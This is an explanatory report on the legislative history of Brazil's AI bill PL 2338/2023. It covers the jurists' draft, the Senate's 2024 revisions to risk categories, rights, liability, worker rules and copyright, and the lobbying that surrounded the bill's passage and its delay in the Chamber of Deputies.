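# Brazil's AI bill PL 2338/2023, from the Senate draft to the stalled vote in the Chamber of Deputies

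## How the bill began and what its first text required (2020 to 2023)

PL 2338/2023 (PL stands for *projeto de lei*, "bill") is a proposed general law on artificial intelligence in Brazil. It takes a risk-based approach, with stricter rules for uses of AI that could do more harm. The Senate passed it on 10 December 2024, but it is not law because the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, has had it since March 2025 and keeps postponing the vote. The Chamber passed a separate bill on digital markets on 3 December 2026, which could put Meta, Amazon, Apple, Alphabet and Microsoft under special antitrust rules, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil's Lower House Passes Big Tech Bill* (2026).

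A Brazilian bill can start in either house of Congress, and the other house reviews it after the first has voted. If the reviewing house approves the text unchanged, the bill goes to the president. If it rejects the text, the bill dies. If it amends the text, the first house decides on the amendments before the bill goes to the president. The president can sign the bill or veto all or part of it, and Congress can override a veto. PL 2338 started in the Senate, which sent it to the Chamber for review on 17 March 2025, according to the official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*. Deputies can therefore rewrite it, but senators will decide whether to accept the changes. An earlier AI bill started in the Chamber, with the Senate as the reviewing house.

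### The Chamber's bill of principles

Deputy Eduardo Bismarck proposed that earlier bill, PL 21/2020. Deputy Luísa Canziani rewrote it as rapporteur (the legislator who writes the report and the revised text that members vote on). The Chamber passed her version on 29 September 2021, by 413 votes to 15 according to TozziniFreire's *House of Representatives approves the Brazilian "Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence"* (2021).

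The text was short. Senator Eduardo Gomes, who later reported on it in the Senate, counted ten articles, including a definition of AI, lists of foundations and principles, and guidelines for public authorities. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Projeto de Lei sobre o desenvolvimento e aplicação de Inteligência Artificial* (2021), highlighted non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of business models and the encouragement of self-regulation through codes of conduct. Deputy Canziani defended the light approach as deliberate, arguing in remarks reported by The Rio Times that technology keeps changing, so Congress should write "a principled law that promotes the use of technology" and not try to limit it. The approach was not unusual for its time. Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota Técnica* (2021), written while the bill was pending, described national efforts elsewhere as traditionally relying on soft law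 in the form of ethical frameworks, technical standards and codes of conduct.

Critics objected to the bill's haste and its substance. The left-wing party PSOL, the only one to oppose the bill, wanted more public hearings, and its leader, Talíria Petrone, warned of gaps that would surface only once the law was in force. On substance, Zanatta and Rielli (2024), in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*, recall that in 2021 and 2022 much of the private sector wanted a law of principles with no mechanism for regulating risk. Their organization, Data Privacy Brasil, told senators that such a law would be ineffective unless it had specific rules for the most dangerous uses. This seems right, because a principle of non-discrimination does not specify what a bank must test before it automates lending, or whom a rejected applicant can ask for reasons. But Canziani had a point about speed,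 since a statute that lists dangerous uses will become outdated, a problem the later text also had to deal with.

### The commission of jurists

Senators also worried that PL 21/2020 was moving too fast and was not robust enough, according to The Brazilian Report. On 3 February 2022 the Senate joined it to two AI bills of its own, and two weeks later the Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, created a commission of jurists to draft a replacement for all three. Pacheco describes what followed in the justification attached to the eventual bill, *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023* (Pacheco, 2023).

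Justice Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva of the Superior Court of Justice chaired the commission, and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes was its rapporteur. The other sixteen members were Ana Frazão, Bruno Bioni, Danilo Doneda (who died before the filing), Fabrício de Mota Alves, Miriam Wimmer, Wederson Siqueira, Claudia Lima Marques, Juliano Maranhão, Thiago Sombra, Georges Abboud, Frederico D'Almeida, Victor Marcel Pinheiro, Estela Aranha, Clara Iglesias Keller, Mariana Valente and Filipe Medon. Bioni is a co-director of Data Privacy Brasil, so one of the critics of the Chamber's bill helped write its replacement. The Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a network of 51 digital rights groups and academic bodies, welcomed the commission in an open letter, *Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, but complained that it lacked diversity and called for an interdisciplinary debate.

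The jurists heard more than seventy experts from government, business, universities and civil society, and received 102 written submissions. They also commissioned a study of AI regulation in more than thirty OECD countries. The hearings of 12 and 13 May 2022 covered governance models, algorithmic racism and civil liability, according to *Nem subjetiva, nem objetiva* (Fernandes, 2022), a later submission to the commission. Its title, "neither subjective nor objective", is a protest against treating fault-based and strict liability as the only two choices.

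The commission delivered its report and a draft law on 6 December 2022. Its task had been to prepare a substitute text for existing bills, and Cueva still described it that way when opening a meeting in April 2022 (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2022). Pacheco instead filed the draft as a new bill on 3 May 2023 (AGORA, *Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023*). If senators had amended PL 21/2020, the Chamber would have had the last word on their amendments. Filing a new bill made the Senate the first house, which gave it the last word on any amendments by the Chamber.

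### Sorting systems by risk

The bill of May 2023 has 45 articles. In his justification, Pacheco starts from the premise that protecting rights is compatible with promoting innovation, since clear rules also give companies legal certainty. The bill's duties are much more specific than anything in PL 21/2020.

Under Article 13, the provider (developer) of any AI system would have to make a preliminary assessment of its risk category before putting it on the market or into service. For general-purpose systems, the assessment would have to include the provider's intended uses. The regulator could reclassify a system. If it moved the system into the high-risk category, the provider would take on all the duties of that category, and could face penalties if the first assessment was fraudulent, incomplete or untrue.

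A provider that found its system to be high-risk would have to send the regulator its assessment (Article 22), while a provider that found otherwise would only have to keep a record. This is a weakness, because the regulator would have to seek out providers that had not classified their systems strictly. Public bodies, however, would have to publish their preliminary assessments whatever the result (Article 21).

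The top category is excessive risk, and Article 14 bans three uses:

- subliminal techniques that lead people to act in ways harmful to their health or safety, or contrary to the foundations of the law;
- exploitation of the vulnerabilities of specific groups, such as those linked to age or disability, with the same result;
- "universal scoring" of people by public authorities, based on social behavior or personality, to decide access to goods, services and public policies, where this is illegitimate or disproportionate.

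The third ban covers only the state, and its last condition leaves room for argument about which scoring is legitimate.

Article 15 separately covers continuous remote biometric identification in public places, such as facial recognition on street cameras. Police could use it only if a specific federal law allowed it and a judge authorized it in connection with an individual criminal case. Its use would also be limited to prosecuting crimes with a maximum sentence above two years, finding victims or missing people, and responding to crimes in progress. Without that federal law, the article would in practice ban police from using it.

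High-risk uses are legal but carry extra duties. Article 17 lists fourteen, several of which the Senate later changed:

1. safety devices in critical infrastructure, such as traffic control and water and electricity networks;
2. education and vocational training, including admissions and the assessment or monitoring of students;
3. hiring, promotion, dismissal, the allocation of tasks and the monitoring of workers;
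4. access to essential private and public services, including eligibility for welfare and social security;
5. credit scoring and assessments of how much debt a person can carry;
6. dispatch and priority-setting for emergency services;
7. the administration of justice, including tools that help judges investigate facts and apply the law;
8. autonomous vehicles, where they could endanger people physically;
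9. health care, including aids to diagnosis and medical procedures;
10. biometric identification;
11. criminal investigation and public security, especially predictions of who will offend, reoffend or become a victim;
12. crime analysis in which police search large datasets about people for hidden patterns;
13. investigations by administrative authorities, where a system weighs the credibility of evidence or predicts offenses from personal profiles;
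14. migration management and border control.

Article 18 addresses Canziani's worry about aging statutes by letting the regulator add new uses to either the banned or the high-risk list. The regulator would first have to consult the relevant sector regulator, hold a public consultation and a hearing, and analyze the regulatory impact. Although this procedure is demanding, the substantive test is easy to meet. Meeting one of nine criteria is enough, and a great many systems could meet the one that covers negative effects on people's exercise of their rights or their use of a service.

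### Duties, rights and liability

The first text listed credit scoring as high-risk. If a bank wanted to score loan applicants with AI, the bank and its supplier would have to document how the system was built, keep automatic logs, test its accuracy and robustness, and manage the data to prevent discriminatory bias (Article 20). The people supervising the system would need to be able to override its output or switch it off.

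They would also have to carry out an algorithmic impact assessment, a documented study of the system's likely effects on people's rights and the measures taken to mitigate those effects (Articles 22 to 26). Professionals with technical, scientific and legal knowledge and functional independence would have to do the work, and the regulator could decide when they must come from outside the provider. The assessment would have four stages: preparation, understanding the risks, mitigating them, and monitoring. Assessors would have to record at least the foreseeable risks and the benefits, how likely and severe any harm would be, how many people it could affect, the test results, and the risk remaining after mitigation. Where harm could be irreversible, they would have to consider even incomplete or speculative evidence. The assessment would continue throughout the system's life, with public participation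 in the updates, and its conclusions, except for trade secrets, would go into a public database.

Whatever the system's risk category, applicants would have the right to know, before dealing with it, that the process is automated, what the system does and what kinds of personal data it uses (Article 7). They could also ask for an explanation after a refusal (Article 8). The explanation would have to be free and in understandable language, and cover the system's logic, the data and criteria behind the decision, and how far the system contributed to it. The bank would have fifteen days to reply and could extend this once by another fifteen.

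Applicants could also contest a decision that had relevant legal effects or significantly affected their interests (Article 9), for instance because it rested on unsuitable data or statistically unreliable methods, and ask for human review (Article 10). An operator could avoid human review only by proving it impossible, and would then have to re-examine the decision by other effective means. A human would have to make the final determination when a decision was hard to reverse or put life or physical safety at risk (Article 11).

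Providers and operators would have to fully repair any damage their AI system caused, however autonomous it was (Article 27). For high-risk and excessive-risk systems, liability would be strict, meaning the victim would not have to prove carelessness, and each company would be liable in proportion to its part in the damage. For all other systems, the company would be presumed at fault unless it proved otherwise. A company could escape liability by proving that it never circulated, used or profited from the system, or that the damage came solely from the victim, a third party or an outside event beyond its control (Article 28). The existing Consumer Defense Code would also continue to apply to consumer cases. The preliminary assessment would affect liability because a provider that accepted a high-risk label would also accept strict liability.

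Two other provisions mattered later. The bill left the choice of regulator to the federal executive and required the chosen authority to coordinate with sector regulators (Articles 32 to 34). Article 42 allowed research institutions, news organizations, museums, archives and libraries to mine copyrighted works for AI systems without infringing copyright, within limits that protected the owners' economic interests. Others could do the same for analytical purposes if they had lawful access to the works and did not communicate them to the public.

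### How large a fine could be

Article 36 sets two limits on fines, and it is easy to misread how they combine. No fine may exceed R$50 million per infringement, about 9 million US dollars at the exchange rate of early December 2026. For private companies there is also a limit of 2% of revenue in Brazil in the last financial year, excluding taxes, counted for the company or its group. The R$50 million is a ceiling on the total and not an alternative to the percentage, so the lower figure applies:

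maximum fine per infringement = the smaller of (2% × Brazilian revenue) and R$50 million

The 2% limit reaches the R$50 million ceiling at a revenue of R$2.5 billion. A company with R$10 million in revenue could pay at most R$200,000 for one infringement. For a company with R$20 billion, 2% would be R$400 million, but the ceiling lowers the maximum to R$50 million. This is 0.25% of its revenue, one-eighth of the share the smaller company could pay.

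Fines for several infringements could add up to more than this. The regulator could also suspend a system, temporarily or permanently, and forbid the use of particular databases. These powers would probably threaten a large company more than the fines. Anyone who supplied or used a banned system would face at least a fine, and a company would also face a partial or total suspension of its activities.

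### What came from Europe

Much of the bill follows the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021 and which was still a draft when Pacheco filed the bill. A law-firm memo, *The Brazilian Bill of Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), called the bill "largely inspired by European legislation", and a witness at a Senate hearing, in a transcript from Senado Federal, said the jurists' report explicitly used the European Union as a reference point. The risk categories come from the European draft, and the three bans closely resemble European ones. So does most of the high-risk list, where the item on police searches of large datasets is nearly a translation. The main additions to that list are health care and autonomous vehicles, since the European draft dealt with medical devices and vehicles through product-safety law.

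The jurists' text differs most from the European Commission's draft in its chapter on rights. The Commission's draft was mainly a product-safety law. It set duties for the companies that make and use AI systems, but gave the people affected no right to an explanation, to contest a decision or to have a human review it. (The final Act of 2024 did add a right to an explanation of certain high-risk decisions.) The jurists put such rights near the front of their text and extended some of them to every AI system. They also included civil liability, which the European draft did not. Their fines were more lenient than the Commission's, which for the worst violations could reach 30 million euros or 6% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher, so the maximum rose with the size of the company.

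## What the Senate changed before it passed the bill (August 2023 to December 2024)

On 15 August 2023 the Senate created the CTIA, a temporary internal committee on artificial intelligence, to examine the jurists' draft together with every other AI bill before the Senate. Carlos Viana chaired it, and Eduardo Gomes, of the right-wing Liberal Party, was its rapporteur. Gomes rewrote the bill several times in 2024. Some of his cuts left it weaker than the May 2023 text, while others only removed duties he had added a few months earlier. Commentators have often confused these two kinds of cuts, which makes some of the Senate's cuts look larger than they were and leads readers to overlook others.

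### The drafts of 2024

Gomes (2024) filed his report, *Parecer*, on 7 June. In it, he used Pacheco's bill as the base for a substitute text, a full rewrite that replaces the earlier version. He kept the risk categories, the compulsory preliminary assessment and the algorithmic impact assessment. He added a section on workers, rules for general-purpose and generative AI, and a requirement to put identifying marks on synthetic content.

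Pacheco's text had left the choice of regulator to the executive. Gomes proposed a national system, the SIA, in which sector regulators such as the Central Bank would oversee AI in their own fields. In the later drafts, the data protection authority, the ANPD, would coordinate them and regulate activities that no sector regulator covers. Gomes conceded in November that the ANPD would need investment and restructuring for this role.

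The June report also replaced the jurists' liability rules, which included strict liability for high-risk systems, with the general rules of the Civil Code and the Consumer Defense Code. Gomes argued that much of AI was already part of daily life and that these codes had proved adequate. Consumers would lose little, since the consumer code already makes companies strictly liable in most cases. Other victims would be worse off than under the 2023 text, because they would usually have to prove fault unless a court treated the activity as inherently risky.

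The committee then delayed its vote for months. It cancelled its meeting of 12 June, and on 18 June two senators asked for time to study a revised report. Gomes read out another revision on 4 July. According to the Senado Federal transcript, Marcos Rogério, also of the Liberal Party, raised a point of order on 9 July about the time allowed for reviewing it. The committee postponed the vote again and met only once more, for a hearing on self-regulation in September, before Gomes presented a new text on 28 November. He counted 470 days of work, five extensions of the committee's deadline and 149 amendments, according to the transcript of that meeting, Senado Federal's *23ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024).

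The table compares the May 2023 text with the 2024 drafts and the text the Senate passed. Article numbers for 2024 are from the November and December versions.

| Point | May 2023 | Drafts, June to November 2024 | December 2024 | Compared with 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring | High-risk (Art. 17) | High-risk in June | Not on the list (Art. 14) | Weaker |
| Social media recommendation | Not on the list | High-risk | Not on the list; left to separate laws (Art. 77) | Harder to regulate later |
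| Workers | Managing workers is high-risk (Art. 17); no labour section | Labour section with rules on mass layoffs and worker participation | Managing workers is high-risk (Art. 14); labour section has guidelines only | Guidelines are new, but individual rights are weaker |
| Preliminary assessment | Compulsory (Art. 13) | Compulsory in June, optional from 28 November | Optional (Art. 12) | Weaker |
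| General-purpose and generative models | Provider includes intended uses in the preliminary assessment (Art. 13) | Separate duties (Arts. 30 and 31) | Separate duties (Art. 30), without the old Art. 31 | Stronger |
| Information integrity as a ground for regulation | Absent (Art. 18) | Present (Arts. 15 and 31) | Absent | No change |

### The high-risk list

The high-risk list shrank from fourteen uses to twelve, judging by Zanatta and Rielli's summary of the December text. Credit scoring was one of the two uses removed. In June, Gomes had rejected Viana's amendment to remove it, arguing that debt assessments undeniably have serious consequences for the people assessed. He did not mention the later deletion in either of his last two presentations to the committee. A regulator could still add credit scoring to the list, or argue that a loan is one of the essential private services that remain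 on it. The second argument is harder to make because the 2023 text listed essential services and credit scoring separately.

The Senate also dropped crime prediction from the high-risk list and banned it. The 2023 text had allowed police to predict who would offend or reoffend, subject to the duties for high-risk systems. Article 13 of the December text prohibits AI that assesses people's traits or past behavior to predict crimes, infractions or reoffending. It also bans autonomous weapons and systems meant to produce or spread child sexual abuse material. On these points the Senate went further than the jurists. However, the high-risk list still includes AI that predicts violations from personal profiles in administrative investigations, so a court would have to decide which uses are banned and which are allowed.

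The Senate, however, loosened the limits on facial recognition. The jurists would have made police wait for a separate federal law before using live biometric identification in public places. The December text itself allows police to use it in criminal investigations with a judge's prior authorization, in searches for victims and missing people, and during crimes in progress that carry more than two years in prison. Police may also use it to recapture fugitives and carry out arrest warrants. Data Privacy Brasil opposed this throughout 2024.

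Other biometric systems now count as high-risk only when they aim to recognize emotions. Gomes had argued in June that mass use of biometric identification had shown it does not usually cause significant harm. The Senate also narrowed several other entries. For example, software that helps select students is high-risk only if it is a determining factor in the decision.

The regulator kept its power to add uses to the high-risk list, although some senators wanted to restrict that power. Gomes argued that a fixed list would stop the law from keeping up with new uses and would give an unfair advantage to companies whose equally risky systems were not on it (Senado Federal, *24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, 2024, transcript of the 5 December meeting). As a compromise, he required regulators to justify each addition more fully (Article 16).

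At Senator Izalci Lucas's request, he also deleted large-scale use from the grounds for additions. He said that most AI systems train on large volumes of data, so the criterion could impose a heavy regulatory burden. But the criterion in the 2023 text concerned how many people a system affects and over how wide an area, not the size of its training data.

### An optional first check

The 2023 text required every provider to make a preliminary assessment of its system's risk category. The most far-reaching change of 28 November made this assessment a voluntary "good practice". Gomes said that incentives for a voluntary assessment would encourage companies to manage risks actively, whereas a legal duty might lead them only to comply. A week later he told the committee that he had relaxed the rules on both kinds of assessment out of respect for economic freedom.

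The high-risk duties apply whether or not a company does the check. If a hospital uses AI for diagnosis in a way that puts patients at significant risk, the system is high-risk and the algorithmic impact assessment is still compulsory. A company can also use a voluntary check as evidence that it complied with the law, as Zanatta and Rielli note. This answers part of the objection, but a company that never checks may not know that it has duties, or may choose not to find out, and the regulator will have no record of its reasoning to inspect. The 2023 text already relied on companies to classify their own systems honestly, and the December text made that classification voluntary.

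The risk label matters more in the December text because more of people's rights depend on it. Zanatta and Rielli write that the chapter on rights did not change in the final stage. That is true from November to December, but the chapter is narrower than in the 2023 text. In the jurists' draft, the rights to get an explanation, contest a decision and have a human review it did not depend on a system's risk category. The December text reserves all three for high-risk systems. For other systems, people keep the right to know that they are dealing with AI, protection against discrimination and protection of their personal data.

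Because the Senate removed credit scoring from the high-risk list, rejected loan applicants would have no right to an explanation under the bill. Brazil's 2018 data protection law still lets people request a review of fully automated decisions about their credit profile, but it does not require a human to carry out the review.

### Large models, social media and information integrity

The jurists finished their draft within days of ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and wrote almost nothing in it about large models. The rules Gomes added in 2024 therefore improve on the first text, even after the December cuts. Article 30 sets duties for developers of general-purpose and generative systems that pose systemic risk, meaning significant harm to people's rights on a large scale. These duties include providing technical documentation and usable instructions, so that companies building on a model can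 understand how it works. Several senators tried to limit the duties further, but Gomes refused.

Gomes removed the old Article 31, which would have required developers of generative AI to identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks before selling their systems, including risks to fundamental rights, the environment, freedom of expression and information integrity. The drafts defined information integrity as the result of an environment that gives people reliable, diverse and accurate information. Article 15 listed the grounds on which regulators could classify more systems as high-risk, and Gomes removed risks to information integrity, freedom of expression, the democratic process and political pluralism from that list.

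The third deletion concerned social media. The drafts had put the AI systems of internet applications on the high-risk list. In June, Gomes had warned that recommendation algorithms on large platforms could bias political debate and sort people into closed groups that keep hearing the same ideas. In December, he called the entry too generic and said its imprecision could harm important sectors and freedom of expression.

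Marcos Rogério, whose amendments prompted much of this, made the fullest case for the cuts. According to the Senado Federal transcript of 5 December, he asked who would have the power to decide which information is reliable, precise or consistent, and warned of a "ministry of truth". Humberto Costa, of the left-wing Workers' Party, had argued earlier in the meeting that the disagreement was artificial, because the bill regulated neither fake news nor the people who spread it. He was concerned with AI as a product, and said that someone who asks a system for an article, and perhaps pays for it, should be able to expect its contents to be true.

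Rogério's objection has force against Article 15, because a regulator that must judge risks to information integrity will eventually have to judge the information itself. It is much weaker against the entry on social media. High-risk status would have required a platform to study and document how its algorithm affects people's rights, but not to show or delete particular posts. If the wording was too broad, Gomes could have narrowed it, but he rejected the amendments that proposed to keep or alter the entry.

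All three deletions undo additions made in 2024, so none of them leaves the bill weaker than it was in May 2023. Article 77, which Gomes inserted in December 2024, probably does make it weaker than the 2023 text. It allows only specific legislation to regulate the circulation of online content where freedom of expression is at stake, and it expressly includes the use of AI to moderate and recommend content. The 2023 text would have let a regulator add recommendation algorithms to the high-risk list on the ground that they harm people's rights. Article 77 appears to rule that out until Congress passes another law.

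Senator Nelsinho Trad had also proposed an amendment to regulate "interactive" AI. Gomes first rejected it as a matter for later regulation. On 5 December he accepted it in part, but only by adding Article 78, which would require the SIA to study periodically whether the law needs updating.

### Workers

The 2023 text had no section on labour. It protected workers mainly through the high-risk list. The 2024 drafts added rules to limit mass layoffs and a right for workers to take part in algorithmic impact assessments. Gomes removed both on 28 November.

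Only a list of guidelines remains, which the authorities are to develop with the Ministry of Labour. The guidelines should reduce the harm AI does to workers, particularly job losses, use AI to improve health and safety, support collective bargaining, and encourage continuous training. They place no obligations on employers. In its *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024), Data Privacy Brasil called the result a step back for workers' fundamental rights and for their right to "protection against automation" under Article 7 of the Constitution.

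Marcos Rogério wanted to delete the rest of the section too, because he thought such measures created bureaucracy and could slow the adoption of AI. Humberto Costa wanted to add a right to human review of algorithmic decisions about workers. He told the committee that people who work through apps already complain of losing their accounts without learning why, and that an algorithm could dismiss someone for the smallest slip. Gomes rejected both proposals. He said the section offered minimum guarantees and the executive was the right place for the debate to mature.

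Suppose a delivery platform builds a system that ranks couriers by customer ratings and by how many orders they accept. The system offers the best orders to couriers at the top and closes the accounts of those at the bottom.

Under the May 2023 text, this system is high-risk. The platform must classify the system's risk before using it, send that classification to the regulator and carry out an impact assessment. A courier who loses an account can demand an explanation within fifteen days, contest the decision and ask for a human to review it. If the decision was wrong and cost the courier income, the platform is strictly liable.

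The mid-2024 drafts would have given couriers a say in the impact assessment. The rules on mass layoffs might have helped them if the platform closed many accounts at once, although platforms usually treat couriers as self-employed and would have disputed that these were layoffs. But couriers would have been worse off in court than under the first text, because they would have had to rely on the Civil Code.

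Under the December text the system is still high-risk, because the list covers performance evaluation, the management of workers and access to self-employment. The platform might argue that its system only distributes orders, since the December list, as Zanatta and Rielli give it, no longer names the allocation of tasks. The platform must still carry out an impact assessment, but the couriers have no right to take part, and the platform need not classify the system first. A courier can still ask for an explanation, contest the decision and request human review, so the text already contains much of what Costa was asking for. But these rights are now weaker. Trade secrets can limit the explanation, the fifteen-day deadline is now a "reasonable" time, and human review depends on the context, the risks and the state of the technology.

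Campaigners protested most about the cuts to protections on layoffs and participation, but the 2023 text had never included them for this courier. Compared with that text, the courier's losses are in individual rights and liability.

### The votes of December 2024

The committee planned to vote on 3 December but postponed it for two days while Gomes dealt with a last round of amendments. On 5 December it approved his text in a symbolic vote, a procedure for agreed matters in which senators do not register individual votes. Brasil de Fato reported that a deal between the government and the opposition had made this possible, after Gomes removed some of the disputed passages on information integrity. Just before the vote, Viana said that only people who manipulate false news fail to defend the integrity of information, although the text no longer included it as a ground for regulation.

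The full Senate agreed the same day to treat the bill as urgent, but senators wanted more time to read it, according to Congresso em Foco's *Senado deixa votação de projeto que regulamenta inteligência artificial para próxima semana* (2024). Randolfe Rodrigues, of the Workers' Party, had said he would reopen the free-expression amendments in the plenary. But on 10 December the parties withdrew all their requests for separate votes, and Gomes recommended rejecting the 31 amendments still pending. Gomes's text passed with one wording change.

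Four senators opposed Pacheco's bill in the plenary, according to its official record: Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta. Congresso em Foco's *Senado aprova regulamentação das IAs* lists only the first three. The vote was symbolic, so there is no tally. Some accounts wrongly call the Senate's approval unanimous. Zanatta and Rielli use the word for the committee's decision, which was also symbolic and drew no recorded objection.

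Digital rights groups mostly decided the bill was worth having. Data Privacy Brasil endorsed the November text despite the losses for workers, because it kept the risk-based approach and balanced innovation with rights. That text still classed social media as high-risk. Zanatta and Rielli maintained the endorsement after social media was removed from the high-risk list, though they described the changes on free expression and information integrity as possible setbacks. They valued the surviving bans, the compulsory impact assessments and the new section on copyright. Their organization had helped write the jurists' draft, so it had a stake in seeing the bill pass, but the protections they list are in the text.

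The Coalizão Direitos na Rede was more guarded. According to Zanatta and Rielli, it had been warning senators about amendments that would remove the copyright rules, yet on 5 December Gomes named it among the supporters of his text, along with the banking and industry federations. Zanatta and Rielli also feared that later amendments would remove the regulator's power to classify more uses as high-risk, and they urged the Chamber to pass the bill without further cuts.

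## Who lobbied over the bill and what they obtained (2023 to 2026)

Business groups had a mixed record in the Senate. Gomes took recommendation algorithms off the high-risk list, as technology companies wanted, but refused industry's request to stop the regulator from extending that list. Artists and publishers gained a right, absent from the 2023 text, to payment for works used to train AI. The influence of lobbying on these outcomes is harder to establish, because Brazilian law does not make lobbyists disclose whom they meet or what they ask for.

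### What the groups asked for

Google and Meta had openly fought an earlier bill, PL 2630/2020 (the "Fake News Bill"), which would have given platforms new responsibilities. Google attacked it on its homepage and Meta bought full-page newspaper advertisements, according to Agência Pública's *The block party* (2025). On the AI bill, technology companies instead worked through associations, law firms and lobbying groups, the Brazilian news site Núcleo reported in an investigation published in English as Pulitzer Center's *How Conflicts Between the Executive and Big Techs Shaped Brazil’s AI Regulation* (2024).

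The National Confederation of Industry (CNI) wanted the law to regulate the final uses of AI but not its development. Like the technology companies, it also wanted regulators to act only on risks named in the law. The development ministry made the best argument for this, that companies invest more readily when they know which rules will apply to them. President Lula's government as a whole took the opposite view, that regulators must be able to add uses as the technology changes.

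Abinee, the electronics manufacturers' association, says in *Brazilian Senate approves AI framework bill* (2026) that it was among the groups whose feedback went into the Senate's text, but it does not identify any provision that it changed.

The banks' public position was vaguer. *Especialistas defendem equilíbrio na regulação da IA no Brasil* (Macario, 2026) reports that speakers at Febraban Tech 2026, the banking industry's technology conference, called for rules that reconcile innovation, legal certainty, data protection and risk management. Banks gained when credit scoring came off the high-risk list, but this does not show that they asked for the change.

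On the other side, digital rights groups argued that the bill would help innovation as well as protect people. Coalizão Direitos na Rede wrote in its *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei N° 2338/2023* (2023) that developers must build transparency and diversity into their systems from the design stage, or AI will entrench structural discrimination. Campaigners also invoked workers' constitutional protection against automation, but the Senate dropped the labour rules that unions had the most to gain from.

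### Influence in the Senate

Rafael Zanatta of Data Privacy Brasil told Núcleo that CNI "really has significant influence on this project". The development ministry confirmed that it had met CNI but said that CNI's proposals "were not fully accepted". CNI had also taken its proposals directly to the Senate. It did not get the closed list of risks, one of its main demands.

The lobbying request that most closely matched the outcome concerned social media. Congresso em Foco's *Parecer de regulamentação da inteligência artificial busca proteger direitos autorais* described intense lobbying by technology companies against the entry that classified internet applications' AI systems as high-risk. Marcos Rogério proposed an amendment to delete the entry, and Gomes accepted it. Reporters Without Borders blamed the deletion on pressure from technology companies and far-right parties.

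That is good evidence of a shared aim, and Núcleo found some evidence that companies also influenced the text. Zanatta said that negotiations with companies over the final text dragged on because the government insisted on keeping the concept of information integrity somewhere in the bill. Brasil de Fato reported that the concept survived as a general principle, so the companies did not get everything they wanted. Anonymous sources in the Senate also told Núcleo it was "common knowledge" that technology companies drafted amendments for senators, but the investigation does not match any amendment to a company's draft. Rogério also had a reason of his own, a fear of censorship that many opposition senators shared. Company lobbying amplified that fear, in Núcleo's account, but probably did not create it.

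The Senate made these claims hard to check. Núcleo asked for the names of outsiders who attended the committee's sessions of 3 to 5 December 2024. The Senate refused, saying that visitors' names are personal information under the data protection law. Earlier that year, Gomes's office had invited written comments on the bill for just two weeks and received more than 2,000 pages. ITS Rio, a technology policy institute, complained on 17 May in its *Requerimento por transparência na consulta pública do Projeto de Lei 2.338/2023* (2024) that the Senate had still not published the comments. Prompt publication would have let outsiders compare the wording of industry submissions with that of senators' amendments.

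Lobbying may also have delayed the bill. Brasil de Fato attributed the committee's failure to vote on an earlier version of Gomes's report to lobbying by technology companies and CNI, and to resistance from the right.

### Paying for works used to train AI

The technology companies lost most clearly on copyright. The 2023 text only created copyright exceptions for data mining and required no payment. The Senate's text allows free use only for non-commercial purposes, by research institutions, journalists, museums, libraries and similar bodies that obtained the works lawfully. Anyone training a commercial system would need the rights holders' consent and have to pay them, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil A.I. Copyright Law Could Deter Investment, Critics Warn*. Rights holders could also prohibit the use, and developers would have to publish summaries of their training data.

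A company that trains a commercial chatbot on Brazilian novels and newspaper archives could have argued under the 2023 text that this was an analytical use and therefore free. Under the Senate's text, it has to disclose what it used and negotiate a price with the novelists and newspapers. The price should be reasonable and proportionate, but the bill gives no formula for it. A university that trains a model on the same works for non-commercial research pays nothing. Newspapers could benefit from both parts of this rule by charging AI companies for their archives and mining other people's works for their own non-commercial projects.

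The record industry association Pro-Música Brasil (2024) wrote to senators in April 2024, asking them to protect rights holders and to require full transparency in the development of generative AI. Musicians led by the singer Marisa Monte argued that without an enforceable duty to pay, AI companies would take the value of creative work and give nothing back. Artists also had allies outside the culture industry, such as Data Privacy Brasil, which in December 2024 listed the attempt to delete the copyright chapter among the moves by industry that worried it most.

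On 3 December 2024, two days before the committee's vote, 22 associations sent senators the letter *Por regras equilibradas de direitos autorais e pela competitividade do Brasil* (Brasscom, 2024). Brasscom represents information technology companies, and the other signatories included the software association ABES, the start-up association ABStartups and the American Chamber of Commerce. More than a third of the signatories represented farming, including garlic growers. The associations asked senators to remove the copyright rules from the bill and debate them separately, or else to allow AI training on copyrighted works unless the rights holder opts out.

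They mainly argued that the proposed rules would lead companies to train fewer models in Brazil and in Brazilian Portuguese, leaving Brazilians with tools that represent their country poorly. They also argued that farmers would have fewer products to make them more efficient and that investors would have less reason to build data centers. The letter called the rules the strictest in the world and pointed to Japan and Singapore, which broadly permit training. The European Union also permits commercial text and data mining unless the rights holder has objected.

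The letter does not show who organized it. The presence of garlic growers might suggest that technology companies recruited them, and Agência Pública reports that technology lobbyists had pressed national confederations with little connection to technology to oppose the Fake News Bill. But the farm groups also had a plausible interest of their own in better software.

The letter failed. Several senators proposed amendments that would have let companies train on online content without paying. Núcleo credits Pacheco, the bill's author and the Senate's president, with rejecting them and resisting attempts to postpone the vote. His support probably contributed much to the artists' success.

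The argument about training abroad depends on what the clause covers. If it covers only training in Brazil, companies can train elsewhere and sell the finished product to Brazilians. Artists would then collect little from the largest models, and Brazil would lose investment. If it covers any model sold in Brazil, companies could not avoid the payment by training abroad. Brazilian associations warn of the first outcome, while American ones object that their members would have to pay for Brazilian content. These complaints assume different readings of the clause and cannot both fully apply, so the Chamber needs to specify whether it covers models trained abroad.

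In October 2025, Gomes responded to the wider warning about investment by saying that companies had kept investing and big technology companies had kept expanding since the Senate's vote (Correio Braziliense, 2025). This is weak evidence, because the bill is not in force and companies may expect the Chamber to soften it.

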